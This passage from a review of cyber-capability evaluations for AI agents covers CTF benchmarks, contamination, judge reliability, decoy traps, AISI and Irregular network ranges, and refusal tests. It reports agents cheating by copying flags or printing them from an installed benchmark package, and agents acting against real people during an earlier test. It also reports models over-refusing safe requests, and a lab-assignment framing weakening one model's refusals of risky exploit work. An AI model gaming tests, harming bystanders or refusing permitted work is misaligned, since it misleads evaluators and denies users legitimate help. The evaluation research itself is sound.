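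The scores depended heavily on which model wrote the summaries. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote them, the same judge scored −0.26, which is worse than chance, and the other three judges also scored below zero. A judge cannot recover evidence that the summary omits or distorts, so reporting only the judge model would hide a major source of error.

People can check the cases a judge flags, as CAISI did, but this doesn't reveal the cases the judge missed. CAISI warns that spot checks may also miss rare behaviour. If 0.3% of runs contain a successful shortcut, someone who reads 100 random transcripts has about a 26% chance of seeing one.

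### Contamination and live contests

A challenge is contaminated when a model was trained on it or its published solution, or can find the solution during the test. *CTFusion* demonstrated the second kind of contamination by adding web search to D-CIPHER, which raised the solve rate from 12.6% to 24.1% across three models and 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench.

Much of this gain came from copying. The researchers found 71 cases of cheating in the transcripts. In 63 the agent copied a flag, and in eight it used a published solution. In one case, the agent installed the benchmark's software package, which contained every flag, and printed the one it needed. The percentages work out to 62 additional solves, so copied flags could account for nearly the whole increase.

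Turning off web search stops agents from finding published solutions, but it also removes a legitimate tool, since human contestants routinely look up techniques. In a live contest, agents can search freely because no one has published solutions yet. CTFusion connects agents to such contests through a single team account. Its software keeps a separate record for each agent and forwards only the first correct flag for each challenge to the contest website. An agent can still attempt a challenge that another has solved, and the public scoreboard shows only one additional team.

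The researchers used CTFusion at five contests in 2025, without adding web search to the agents. The average solve rate was 6.3%, compared with 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench. The rate fell from 16.9% to 7.1% for GPT-4.1, from 15.0% to 6.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 11.4% to 5.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Either memorised solutions or harder challenges could explain the gap. The two sets had broadly comparable CTFtime weights, which are ratings of each contest, but the researchers consider this a coarse measure of difficulty and call their evidence suggestive. The models ranked in the same order on both sets, but this is weak evidence that contamination doesn't affect rankings. The live results correspond to 25, 22 and 18 solves out of 352 for the three models, and such small gaps could easily be due to chance.

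In another test, the researchers told D-CIPHER not to use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about the challenge. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. The researchers attribute the fall largely to contamination, but a model that took the instruction literally would also have to ignore what it knows about encryption or Linux, which would hurt it on a new challenge too. Giving the same instruction in a live contest would show how much of the fall comes from the wording alone.

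### Rewritten families of challenges

Fresh contests remove the published solution, but they also change the problem. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) kept the problem and changed its appearance. Their tool, Evolve-CTF, turns a Python challenge into 24 versions, including the original, that all behave the same way. They used a reference solution to confirm that the new versions were still solvable.

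The study applied the method to two Cybench challenges and 14 from InterCode, and tested 13 configurations of nine models with five runs per version. The near-perfect score on the originals was expected, because the challenges were chosen from those that earlier models could solve reliably.

| Change to the program | Solve rate |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| New names for variables, functions and classes | 97.3% |
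| Irrelevant comments | 97.0% |
| Redundant conditions and error handling | 95.1% |
| Unused functions | 94.3% |
| Loops that never run | 88.5% |
| All four kinds of insertion | 64.0% |
| New names and all four kinds of insertion | 55.7% |
| Obfuscation, which also encrypts text and compresses the code | 28.4% |

The models did not depend on familiar names. Combining the insertions made the challenges much harder than using any one alone, even though Honarvar and colleagues kept the total amount of added code similar. Agents nearly doubled their use of command-line tools on the combined versions, often to search for the few lines that mattered.

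Memorised flags probably explain little of the 98% score on the original challenges, unless models needed to recognise the code before they could recall the flag. Obfuscating a program does not change its flag, so a model that remembered the flag could submit it without understanding the program. On three of the 16 challenges, models only had to run the supplied script, and they solved nearly every version. If those three are counted as always solved, the success rate on obfuscated versions of the other 13 was only about 12%.

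In 97.9% of failures, the agent reached its limit of 200,000 tokens, so the falling solve rates don't show that models lacked the skill to solve the altered programs. In one failed run on an obfuscated challenge, DeepSeek correctly identified that it had to decompress the code, but an error in its script used up much of its token allowance. AISI's later cyber tests allowed up to 50 million tokens, 250 times as many, and a limit that high might have raised the scores considerably.

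Rewriting a challenge also doesn't prevent one kind of contamination, in which an agent with internet access copies the old flag. Giving each version a new flag would prevent this.

### False clues inside a challenge

Fixed benchmarks usually don't try to deceive the agent, but a real attacker or defender could plant false evidence. In *AgentLSD*, Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) built 11 new web challenges to test how such evidence affects agents. They generated a new flag for every run and had not published the challenges or solutions, so the models could not have memorised any of them.

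Six models first attempted the unaltered challenges and captured 136 flags in 330 runs, or 41%. GPT-5 did best, with 32 flags in 55 runs. Golinelli and colleagues then added one of 14 traps at a time, keeping the vulnerability, solution and flag-checking rules the same. Some traps directed the agent to a fake administrator page or a non-existent backup file. Others suggested a false flag format or made a wrong result look confirmed.

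The reported effects cover five of the easier challenges. GPT-OSS 120B was affected most, typically losing half to two-thirds of its solves when a trap offered a false goal or a tempting place to explore. Gemma-4 31B lost almost none. Agents that still found the flag typically needed about 20 more turns and 2,000 more reasoning tokens. On one challenge with a false confirmation page, Gemma still succeeded in all five attempts but took 39 more turns than its usual ten.

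Golinelli and colleagues also recorded whether agents followed the decoys.

| Model | Runs that followed a decoy | Solve rate if it followed one | Solve rate if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 57% | 87% | 85% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 39% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 47% | 28% | 65% |

They conclude that leaving a decoy quickly matters more than avoiding it. GPT-OSS 120B spent a median of about 14 steps on decoys, compared with roughly four for the other two models. That supports the conclusion, but the solve rates in the table do not prove it. An agent that is already struggling explores for longer and has more chances to find a decoy, so following one may be a result of the agent's difficulty as well as a cause of it.

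The comparison between runs with and without traps is stronger, because only the added material differs. But it has only five runs for each combination of model, prompt, challenge and trap, and no control with harmless extra text. In addition, the agents' explicit task was to find a flag. Hints in a puzzle usually come from an organiser who wants people to find the solution, so an agent might be more likely to follow a planted clue there than on an ordinary website.

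A yes-or-no score would miss most of what changed for Gemma, which still solved its challenges but took many more turns. It would also miss an attempt to submit a fake flag, since the checker rejects the flag and lets the agent continue. Counting turns and wrong submissions reveals both without a judge's opinion.

### Partial credit

Al-Kaswan and colleagues designed DeepRed for challenges that agents rarely finish. They chose ten practice machines from the website HackMyVM and divided each published solution into checkpoints, such as finding a password or gaining administrator access. An agent's score is the share of checkpoints it reaches. The researchers ran ten models three times on each machine, with up to 60 steps per run.

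GPT-5.1 Codex Max had the best average, 35%. The next four models scored between 20% and 22%, and Nemotron-3 Nano came last with 5%. In preliminary tests no agent had captured a final flag on any of the machines, so counting only final flags would have given them all zero. The researchers set a price limit, so they tested fairly cheap models, and the results don't show what the strongest models of 2026 could do.

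The checkpoints show where agents got stuck, which a yes-or-no score would not. Most progress came in the first 20 steps, after which agents often repeated failed commands or started over. Some gained access to an ordinary user's account and then searched for the flag without trying to become administrator. Agents did better on machines with a conventional web attack than on those that required an unusual discovery.

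However, the percentages depend on how the designer divides the solution into checkpoints. An agent that reaches three of ten checkpoints scores 30%. If the designer had split one of those three into three smaller ones, the same run would score five out of 12, or 42%. So GPT-5.1's 35% doesn't mean that it was a third of the way to taking over a typical machine. An agent could also earn too little credit for a valid attack that follows a different route from the checkpoints. Al-Kaswan and colleagues saw no such attacks in their manual checks, but recommend a separate list of checkpoints for each route where several exist.

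Shao and colleagues grade the quality of an agent's work as well as its progress. Their tool, CTFJudge, has Claude 3.7 Sonnet compare the agent's run with one expert solution. It scores six aspects: understanding of the vulnerability, thoroughness of information gathering, method of exploitation, technical accuracy, efficiency and adaptability. The CTF Competency Index (CCI) is their weighted average:

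CCI = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + w₆F₆

Each F is the score for one aspect, and the weights w add up to 1. Shao and colleagues gave every aspect a weight of one-sixth.

On CTFTiny, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 32 challenges and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 24, but Pro had the higher average CCI. Shao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Pro reasoned in a more structured way and Flash worked less systematically. Successful and failed runs scored about the same for information gathering and understanding the vulnerability, but failed runs scored much lower for exploitation, efficiency and adaptability. This suggests that agents often understood the flaw but could not turn it into a working attack.

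The Gemini result could also reflect the standard of comparison. CTFJudge compares each run with a human solution, so an effective but unusual approach may lose marks. It might also mark down a run's method because the run failed, and Shao and colleagues report no check of CTFJudge's grades against those of human graders. For someone worried about misuse, Flash's eight additional flags may matter more than Pro's tidier methods.

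Weighting the six aspects equally is also a choice, and it can change which agent ranks higher. Suppose that Agent A scores 90 for both understanding and information gathering and 50 for each of the other four aspects, while Agent B scores 60 throughout. With equal weights, A leads by 63 to 60. If exploitation counts for half of the total and the other five aspects share the rest equally, B leads by 60 to 58. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that fixed weights may not suit unusual challenges. Publishing all six scores would let readers apply their own weights.

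Explanations of failure also vary with the method. CTFJudge most often attributed failures to gaps in knowledge, out of 21 possible reasons. Al-Kaswan and colleagues read transcripts themselves and concluded that agents generally knew the tools but planned poorly over many steps. The two teams tested different models on different tasks, so both may be right. Using CTFJudge to label DeepRed's transcripts would show how much of the disagreement comes from the judge.

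## Tests that remove the puzzle's built-in clues

An audit can confirm that an agent really attacked its target, but not that it could have done so without the help a contest gives. A typical CTF prompt includes the target's address, states that the target contains a flaw, and describes a flag that marks the end of the job. It also implies that the flaw can be exploited.

A person testing a company's software has none of these assurances. Another protection may stop an attacker from exploiting a real flaw. There is also no hidden string to show that the work is finished, so the tester has to decide when to stop looking.

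### How information alone can raise a solve rate

Suppose that a solver who examines a flawed program has a 5% chance of finding the flaw in each hour, however long the search has already lasted. A contestant knows that the flaw is there, so another hour is always worth the same. A tester of ordinary software may believe that only one program in five has such a flaw. After n hours without success, the probability that this program has one is

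P(flaw | n failures) = q(1 − p)^n / [q(1 − p)^n + 1 − q]

where q is the starting probability (0.2) and p is the hourly chance of finding a flaw that exists (0.05). After ten hours the probability has dropped from 20% to 13%. The next hour then has about a 0.65% chance of success, compared with 5% for the contestant, and the tester may sensibly move on to another program.

If the program has a flaw, a solver who stops after ten hours finds it 40% of the time, and one who stops after forty hours finds it 87% of the time. A contestant who stops after forty hours would therefore have a higher solve rate than a tester who stops after ten, even if they were equally skilled and equally willing to attack.

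In one small example, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored much higher after Glazunov and Brand added to its prompt one sentence about finding and exploiting a vulnerability.

Researchers can remove such clues by changing only the prompt or by changing the target, for instance by adding machines with no known flaw. Most have changed the target, which alters the technical problem as well as the information the model is given.

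### PACEbench

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *PACEbench*, object that CTF benchmarks work under a "presumption of guilt", because the agent always faces a machine that the designers have made vulnerable. Their benchmark starts from 17 known flaws in real web software, each on a single host. For 15 of these, they report human success rates from a public training platform, which range from 30% to 87%.

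The same flaws are then reused in harder settings. Seven "blended" tasks give the agent several services at once, without saying how many are vulnerable. In five chained tasks, the agent has to break into one machine to reach the next. Three more tasks place a web application firewall, which filters out suspicious requests, in front of a simple flaw. The software generates a new flag for each flaw, so success is still easy to check, but in a blended task the agent can't tell from finding one flag whether it has finished.

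Each model had five attempts at every task and got credit if at least one succeeded. Liu and colleagues report the scores as fractions, which match the following counts of flags.

| Model | Single host (17 flags) | Blended (19 flags) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7 (41%) | 5 (26%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 6 (35%) | 5 (26%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 (29%) | 4 (21%) |
| o4-mini | 5 (29%) | 3 (16%) |
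| Qwen3-32B | 2 (12%) | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 (6%) | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 |

All six models that found any flags did worse on the blended tasks. Harder flaws can't explain the drop, because the blended tasks reuse 15 of the 17 single-host flaws, and the three flaws they use more than once are among the easier ones for people.

Benign hosts explain at most part of Claude's drop, though Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to them and say such hosts severely degrade an agent's ability to choose targets. Only two of the seven blended tasks include benign hosts, in the form of up-to-date copies of Gitea (a program for hosting code) and WordPress. In the other five tasks, which hold 15 of the 19 flags, every service is vulnerable. Claude found five flags in total, so even if all five came from those tasks, its rate there was only 33%, below its 41% on single hosts.

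The paper's main example has the same problem. Several models could exploit a certain file-upload flaw on its own, but none could when it was one of three targets. All three services were vulnerable, so the example shows that an agent can do worse with more than one target, but not what happens when it can no longer assume that a target is vulnerable.

The step limits may account for some of the difference. Agents had up to 80 steps for a single host and 150 for a blended task, or 50 per service with three services and 30 with five. The two weakest models that found any flags, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3, also often exceeded their context windows of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, according to Liu and colleagues.

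The choice of harness mattered about as much as the choice of setting. Liu and colleagues also ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in CAI, the Alias Robotics agent, where it scored 0.18 lower on single hosts (three flags) and 0.05 lower on blended tasks (one flag) than in their own agent. In CAI, Claude found about 24% of the single-host flags and 21% of the blended ones, so the drop from single-host to blended tasks almost disappears. There are too few flags to tell from either result how large the effect of withholding information is.

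No model got past a firewall, and Liu and colleagues conclude that current models don't pose a general threat of cyberattack. That conclusion applied to mid-priced models from 2025, and the institute and company results from late 2026 have made it outdated.

### CTFExplorer

*CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) removes a different set of clues by running 40 web challenges together on one virtual machine, without telling the agent what they are. The challenges come from sources including NYU CTF Bench, SekaiCTF and Google's contest. The agent receives no challenge descriptions or list of vulnerabilities. It first scans the machine to see which services are running, then probes each one to work out what it is.

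These tests aim to put an agent in a position like that of a contestant facing a full board, who has to judge which challenges look promising and when to abandon one. But the harness automates many of these decisions. It queues every discovered service and assigns each one to a separate team of agents with its own budget. An agent starts with the address, port and type of one service and can't switch to another. When to bring in a fresh agent and when to declare a target a dead end also depend partly on the harness's rules.

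All 40 services are also vulnerable. The agents don't know which attack will work, but they never spend their budget on a service that has no vulnerability.

| Model | Flags submitted | Correct | Share of the 40 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13 | 11 | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 8 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 7 | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 | 7 | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 5 | 12.5% |
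| Qwen 3.5 | 7 | 5 | 12.5% |

These scores are low compared with the 89% that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.5 on Cybench, but the challenges, budgets and harnesses also differ, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the missing clues. A Cybench web task may also supply the site's source code, whereas a CTFExplorer agent starts with little more than a port number. To measure the effect of presenting the targets together, Rani and colleagues would need to run the same 40 challenges one at a time with their usual descriptions. They report no such baseline.

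The absolute scores are uncertain too. In an appendix on budgets, GPT-5.2 solves 22 to 25 of the same 40 entry points (55% to 62.5%), depending on the settings. That is hard to reconcile with the seven correct flags in the main results.

The appendix has more useful evidence on when to stop. With the smallest budget per agent and up to ten agents in sequence, GPT-5.2 used an average of 1.2 agents on the targets it solved and 8.1 on those it didn't. When one agent got stuck, handing the problem to another seldom helped. In the hourly example, the chance of success stays constant throughout the search, but here it seems to have fallen quickly, even though a flaw was always present. Knowing that a solution exists may therefore help less when an agent keeps repeating its mistakes.

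Rani and colleagues also built two longer scenarios, with five flags in total, in which some services are invisible until the agent has broken into a public one. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each found two flags, and the other four models each found one. All six models resolved both visible entry points, and most of the flags they missed were in the hidden parts of the network.

### CTF tasks and network attacks at the AI Security Institute

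The UK's AISI provides the best comparison between puzzles and longer attacks because it tests the same models on both. Its CTF suite has 95 narrow tasks in four difficulty tiers, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tiers range from problems for technically minded non-experts to expert-level problems.

For longer attacks, AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several machines. One range, The Last Ones, represents a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A range removes some of the clues in a CTF task, since the model has to find out which machines matter and in what order to attack them. But the model can still assume that a solution exists,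 because the designers arranged the vulnerabilities into a chain.

In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert CTF tasks. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten attempts.

The length of the attack could account for the entire fall from 73% to 30%, even if leaving the puzzle format had no effect. If each of the 32 steps has the same chance s of success and one failure ends the run, the chance of finishing is s^32. A model that finishes 30% of the time therefore needs s = 0.3^(1/32), or about 96%. With a 73% chance at each step, it would finish fewer than one run in 20,000. An average step of the range must therefore be much easier for Mythos Preview than an expert CTF task.

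Under the same simple model, an average run would complete about 18 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22, which suggests that its failures came disproportionately late in the chain. Three successes in ten runs also leave a wide margin of error, with a 95% interval for the success rate of roughly 7% to 65%.

AISI also set different token limits, allowing up to 50 million for an expert CTF task and 100 million for the range, where scores were still rising at the limit. The range had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so Mythos Preview's result is evidence only about weakly defended networks.

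It's also easy to misread why a model failed a range. Mythos Preview didn't complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control equipment, but AISI found that the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. Its failure is therefore little evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

Across models, the two kinds of test gave broadly the same order. dig.watch lists later results on AISI's expert tasks for four models:

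- GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts.
- Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, slightly below its earlier 73%, and remained the only other model to have completed the range.
- GPT-5.4 scored 52.4%.
- Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%.

The two models well ahead on the CTF tasks were also the two that could finish the range. Their CTF results could not have predicted which of them would do better on the range, but the difference there, between two and three successes in ten, is also too small to show which is better.

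Results can also differ between versions of the same model. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The improvement on The Last Ones could easily be luck. Completing Cooling Tower is firmer evidence of progress, since no earlier model had done it.

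### Zero Energy, a network without a planted route

AISI warned in April 2026 that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish the strongest models from one another. It then spent five months building Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the main change from The Last Ones is that the designers used stronger security controls and planted no route to compromise, so nobody could be sure beforehand that the network could be broken into.

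Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with separate areas for corporate systems, administration and research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on the machines that blocks suspicious activity. A model started on a machine with security tools and a connection to the network, but without login details. Its instructions contained only the objective.

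The objective was to gain control of the research area's Windows systems by recovering a scrambled form of the main administrator's password, which was in effect the flag. Zero Energy removed the planted route but kept a precise target and a clear signal that the job was finished.

AISI switched off the safeguards that limit cyber assistance, so refusals probably had little to do with the results.

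| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs. Its fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) puts the cost of that run at about $50. If the runs are independent, the twelve successes are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range is above about 78%, because a model with that rate would succeed twelve times in a row only 5% of the time.

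Both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses about unfamiliar services, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges, perhaps because earlier models were less capable or because those ranges could be solved without it.

A misconfigured router made the task easier than AISI had planned by letting the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this as starting "from a position of assumed compromise". Since the mistake was present throughout, the results are much stronger evidence about what the models can do inside a network than about whether they can get in. Real networks contain configuration errors too, but these runs don't show how the models would have done without this one.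 AISI plans to test starting outside the network and starting inside it separately.

The range had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts and shut the intruder out. Such a team would have a long time to notice a model that needs 15 hours. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in password protections, because it didn't work well on simulated machines, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, that gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search through.

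Internet access was off throughout. AISI had tightened its controls after agents acted against real people during an earlier test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) mentions the incident.

When designers plant no route, a success proves that one existed, but a failure could mean either that the model lacked skill or that there was nothing to find. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures became informative only because the Astra models succeeded on the same network, which showed that there was a route to find. Thesis9 notes that Sol might still have succeeded with more time, more tokens or a different prompt.

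Zero Energy also doesn't show what the models believed. AISI did not plant a route, but a model given a single objective and a machine full of hacking tools may well assume that somebody has made the objective achievable. If so, the model still had the encouragement that a contest provides, even though the designers could not guarantee that a solution existed.

### Irregular's tests and the problem of judging difficulty

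The testing company Irregular worked with OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra three sets of tests, which it describes in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. One of them, FrontierCyber, goes further than Zero Energy by using real, current software and hardware instead of a network built for the purpose. The model receives an objective that a tester can verify, such as altering a particular text message on a phone. No one has planted a flaw for it to find, and depending on the challenge, it may have to discover an unknown vulnerability or work out how to use a known one in a realistic configuration.

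GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Some of Astra's solutions used previously unknown flaws in a widely used database and in a browser's JavaScript engine. The browser attack worked only because Irregular had disabled the sandbox that normally contains such attacks, so an attack on an ordinary user would need a second flaw to escape it.

Contest organisers can measure difficulty by how quickly people find the flag. Liu and colleagues used the share of people who succeeded, and AISI estimated how long an expert would need to carry out a known attack. None of these methods works for a target that nobody has broken into, so Irregular groups the FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty.

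| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The predictions were only partly right. Sol did about equally well on the first three groups, and both models scored higher on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Some challenges may be easier for a model than for the people who rated them, as with the Cybench tasks that Meta grouped by human solving time. A rater may also overestimate a product's security and can't find out until somebody breaks it.

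The Elite score of zero is particularly hard to interpret, because the challenges may be too hard for both models, or some of the systems may have no flaw that would let a model achieve the objective. Any of the 140 challenges that Astra failed to solve may be impossible for the same reason. If 26 of them were, Astra solved 43% of the 200 possible challenges, rather than 38% of all 226. Comparing two models on the same challenges mostly avoids this problem, since an impossible challenge lowers both scores.

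Testers could revise the difficulty ratings after a model succeeds, for instance by recording how long the attack took. That would help with solved challenges, but unsolved ones would still have only predicted ratings. It would also be circular to rate challenges by which models solve them and then use those ratings to show that better models solve harder challenges.

Irregular's second test, CyScenarioBench, has ten long scenarios in which a model has to plan an attack, carry out many stages and recover when something goes wrong. Astra's average success rate was 59% and Sol's was 27%. Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. Irregular says that FrontierCyber has no planted flaws but doesn't say this of CyScenarioBench, so CyScenarioBench is better evidence of how models handle long attacks than of how they perform without built-in clues.

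### Whether CTF scores predict results on ranges

Irregular's third set, Atomic Challenges, contains 22 short, clearly defined tasks, which makes it the closest of the three sets to a conventional CTF. Together with AISI's results, its results show how the same two models perform on tests with progressively fewer built-in clues.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic: network attacks | 94% | 100% |
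| Atomic: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber | 15% | 38% |
| Zero Energy | 0% | 100% of completed runs |

The short tasks mostly ranked the better model first, but they would have been a poor guide to the gap on Zero Energy, where one model always succeeded and the other never did. On short network attacks, the two models were six points apart and both scored close to 100%. Scores that high may hide small differences in reliability that add up over a long attack. A model with a 99% chance of success at each of 100 steps would finish 37% of the time, while one with a 95% chance would finish less than 1% of the time.

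A high CTF score is therefore a reasonable sign that a model is one of the stronger ones, as AISI's results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also suggest. But it is a poor predictor of how often the model will complete a whole intrusion. Low scores on short tasks would be more informative, because a model that can't exploit a single known flaw is unlikely to exploit several in sequence.

These results do not isolate the effect of removing the contest's clues, because the tests also differ in length, tools, budgets, starting access and defences. Each of these could change a score as much as the missing information does. Astra did far better on Zero Energy than on FrontierCyber, although neither had a planted route, so lacking one does not by itself make a test hard.

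A cleaner experiment would use the same vulnerable programs in every run and change only one sentence in the prompt. In some runs, the tester would tell the model that the program contains an exploitable flaw, and in others that it may or may not contain one. The model would have the same permission to attack in every run, and the tester would count refusals separately.

The tester should also include programs with no known flaw, and record how long the agent spends on them and whether it reports a break-in that didn't happen. PACEbench gives no credit for recognising that a service is secure and moving on, though real penetration testers do this routinely. Telling an agent that a flaw exists might help it solve more of the vulnerable programs but also lead it to make more false reports on secure ones.

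Such an experiment would have to be much larger than PACEbench. If each prompt were tested on a separate set of programs, a tester would need about 150 programs per set to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 41% to 26% at the usual 5% significance threshold. Testing both prompts on the same programs would reduce that number.

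## Experiments on stated purpose and refusals

If models treat a contest prompt as permission, they should refuse less often when a prompt states a legitimate purpose. Researchers have tested several purposes, though rarely a capture-the-flag contest, and have found that stating a purpose can make refusals either less or more common.

### CyberDualEval's three phases and risk score

The most direct test comes from Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, published in November 2026. They assembled 430 tasks from vulnerable software, mostly real web applications and services, and included 14 binary exploitation challenges from Cybench. Each task has three phases, which a model receives as separate requests in fresh sessions:

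1. In the analysis phase, the model gets the source code and has to find and explain a vulnerability.
2. In the proof-of-concept phase, it also gets a description of the vulnerability and has to demonstrate it, for example by making the program crash.
3. In the exploit phase, it has to turn the vulnerability into an attack, such as running its own code on the target or retrieving private data.

The researchers count every analysis as safe and every exploit as risky. A proof of concept can be either, since some only crash a program and others leave little work for an attacker. Three security experts therefore gave each one a Task Weaponization Score from 1 to 4, based on how much more work someone would need to do to use it in an attack. Level 1 shows only that the flaw is real and reachable. Level 2 gives an attacker a limited effect, such as overwriting a small area of memory. Level 3 provides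 a powerful capability that still needs engineering, and level 4 achieves the attack directly or nearly so. The researchers treat levels 1 and 2 as safe, which gives the benchmark 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

Pairs of experts chose the same level only 52.5% of the time, but they agreed 82.4% of the time on whether a task was safe or risky. An experiment with two open-weight models supports where the line between safe and risky was drawn. When Saebo and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a working level 4 proof of concept, it built exploits for 26 of 27 tasks, compared with 15 without it. Level 3 examples helped less, raising its total from 14 to 17 of 24. The researchers saw a jump in usefulness between levels 2 and 3.

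The models' refusals depended far more on the type of request than on its risk. Five of the seven closed-weight models refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit, including the 157 safe requests for proofs of concept. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93.0% of the safe proof-of-concept requests but only 75.8% of the risky ones, the reverse of what the researchers wanted. The researchers score each model by adding the share of safe requests it accepts to the share of risky requests it refuses, then subtracting 1. Accepting every analysis request and refusing everything else would score 0.733. GPT-6 Astra came closest to that score, with 0.724, because it did the same except that it refused five analysis requests.

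### Four stated purposes

Saebo and colleagues tested whether a stated purpose changes these decisions by giving five models a 50-task subset with different introductions. The introductions described the work as a university lab assignment, defensive work on the user's own software, a security test for a client, or a benchmark of the model's abilities. Each version contained 150 requests, 73 safe and 77 risky.

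GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash barely changed. The other two models changed most under the lab-assignment wording.

| Model and measure | No stated purpose | Lab assignment | Range across all four purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, safe requests accepted | 53.4% (39 of 73) | 37.0% (27 of 73) | 37.0–50.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, risky requests refused | 54.5% (42 of 77) | 20.8% (16 of 77) | 20.8–50.6% |

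The same introduction made Opus 5.5 less useful for harmless work, though the model still refused every risky request. Terra became more willing to do dangerous work and accepted as many safe requests as before.

The researchers ran each request only once, so some of the change could be luck. Terra's drop is too large for luck to be a good explanation. Even if all 16 requests it refused under the lab wording were ones it had previously accepted, chance would produce such an uneven split only about once in a thousand times. The result for Opus 5.5 is less certain. It had refused every proof of concept in the full test, so the 39 safe requests it accepted were probably all among the 50 analyses. The probability of a drop to 27 by chance is between 0.05% and 6%, depending on how many requests moved in the opposite direction. These calculations treat the requests as independent, although several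 come from the same task. All four purposes are also compared with the same baseline run, so an unusual baseline would make all of them appear to have an effect.

The wording of the task may affect refusals more than the stated purpose does. Opus 5.5 accepted about 221 of the 430 analyses. The reported scores imply that it solved 147 of the 190 that have an automatic check, so it accepted at least 77% of those and at most about 74 of the other 240, or 31%. The prompts for the checked analyses name the files to examine and ask for a structured answer, while the others let the model search more freely. The gap could instead come from differences in the software, since three-quarters of the unchecked analyses come from one collection of vulnerable web applications and services.

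None of the four introductions simply says that the task is a CTF challenge. The benchmark version comes closest, naming Cybench as an example of a source, but it mainly tells the model that someone is evaluating it and asks for its best effort. Each introduction also mixes a purpose with details about the setting, and no run used a neutral paragraph of similar length. A test of contest framing would need that neutral paragraph, a plain statement that the task is a contest challenge, and several runs of each.

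Zhang and colleagues credit the "cybersecurity challenge" line in Cybench's prompt with making refusals rare, but they report no refusal rate for the same tasks without it. Even if they had, the comparison would not isolate the effect of the contest wording, because the line also gives the model an expert role and a purpose.

### Why filters account for nearly every refusal

In the full CyberDualEval test, provider filters caused 5,586 of the closed-weight models' 5,614 refusals, or 99.5%. The models themselves declined only 28 times.

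The models might themselves have refused some of the other 5,586 requests. The harness stops a run as soon as the provider blocks it or switches to a weaker model, and records no further decisions by the original model. For GPT-6 Astra, 863 of 865 refusals came immediately, so the filter acted too early to show what the model would have done.

A small follow-up with GPT-5.6 Terra suggests that the model would have declined some of the requests that the filter usually stops first. When each phase of a task started afresh, the filter stopped 43 requests and the model declined one. When Terra kept its record of the earlier phases, the filter stopped 35 and the model declined six, so the total fell only from 44 to 41. This is only a hint, because it comes from a single run of 50 tasks.

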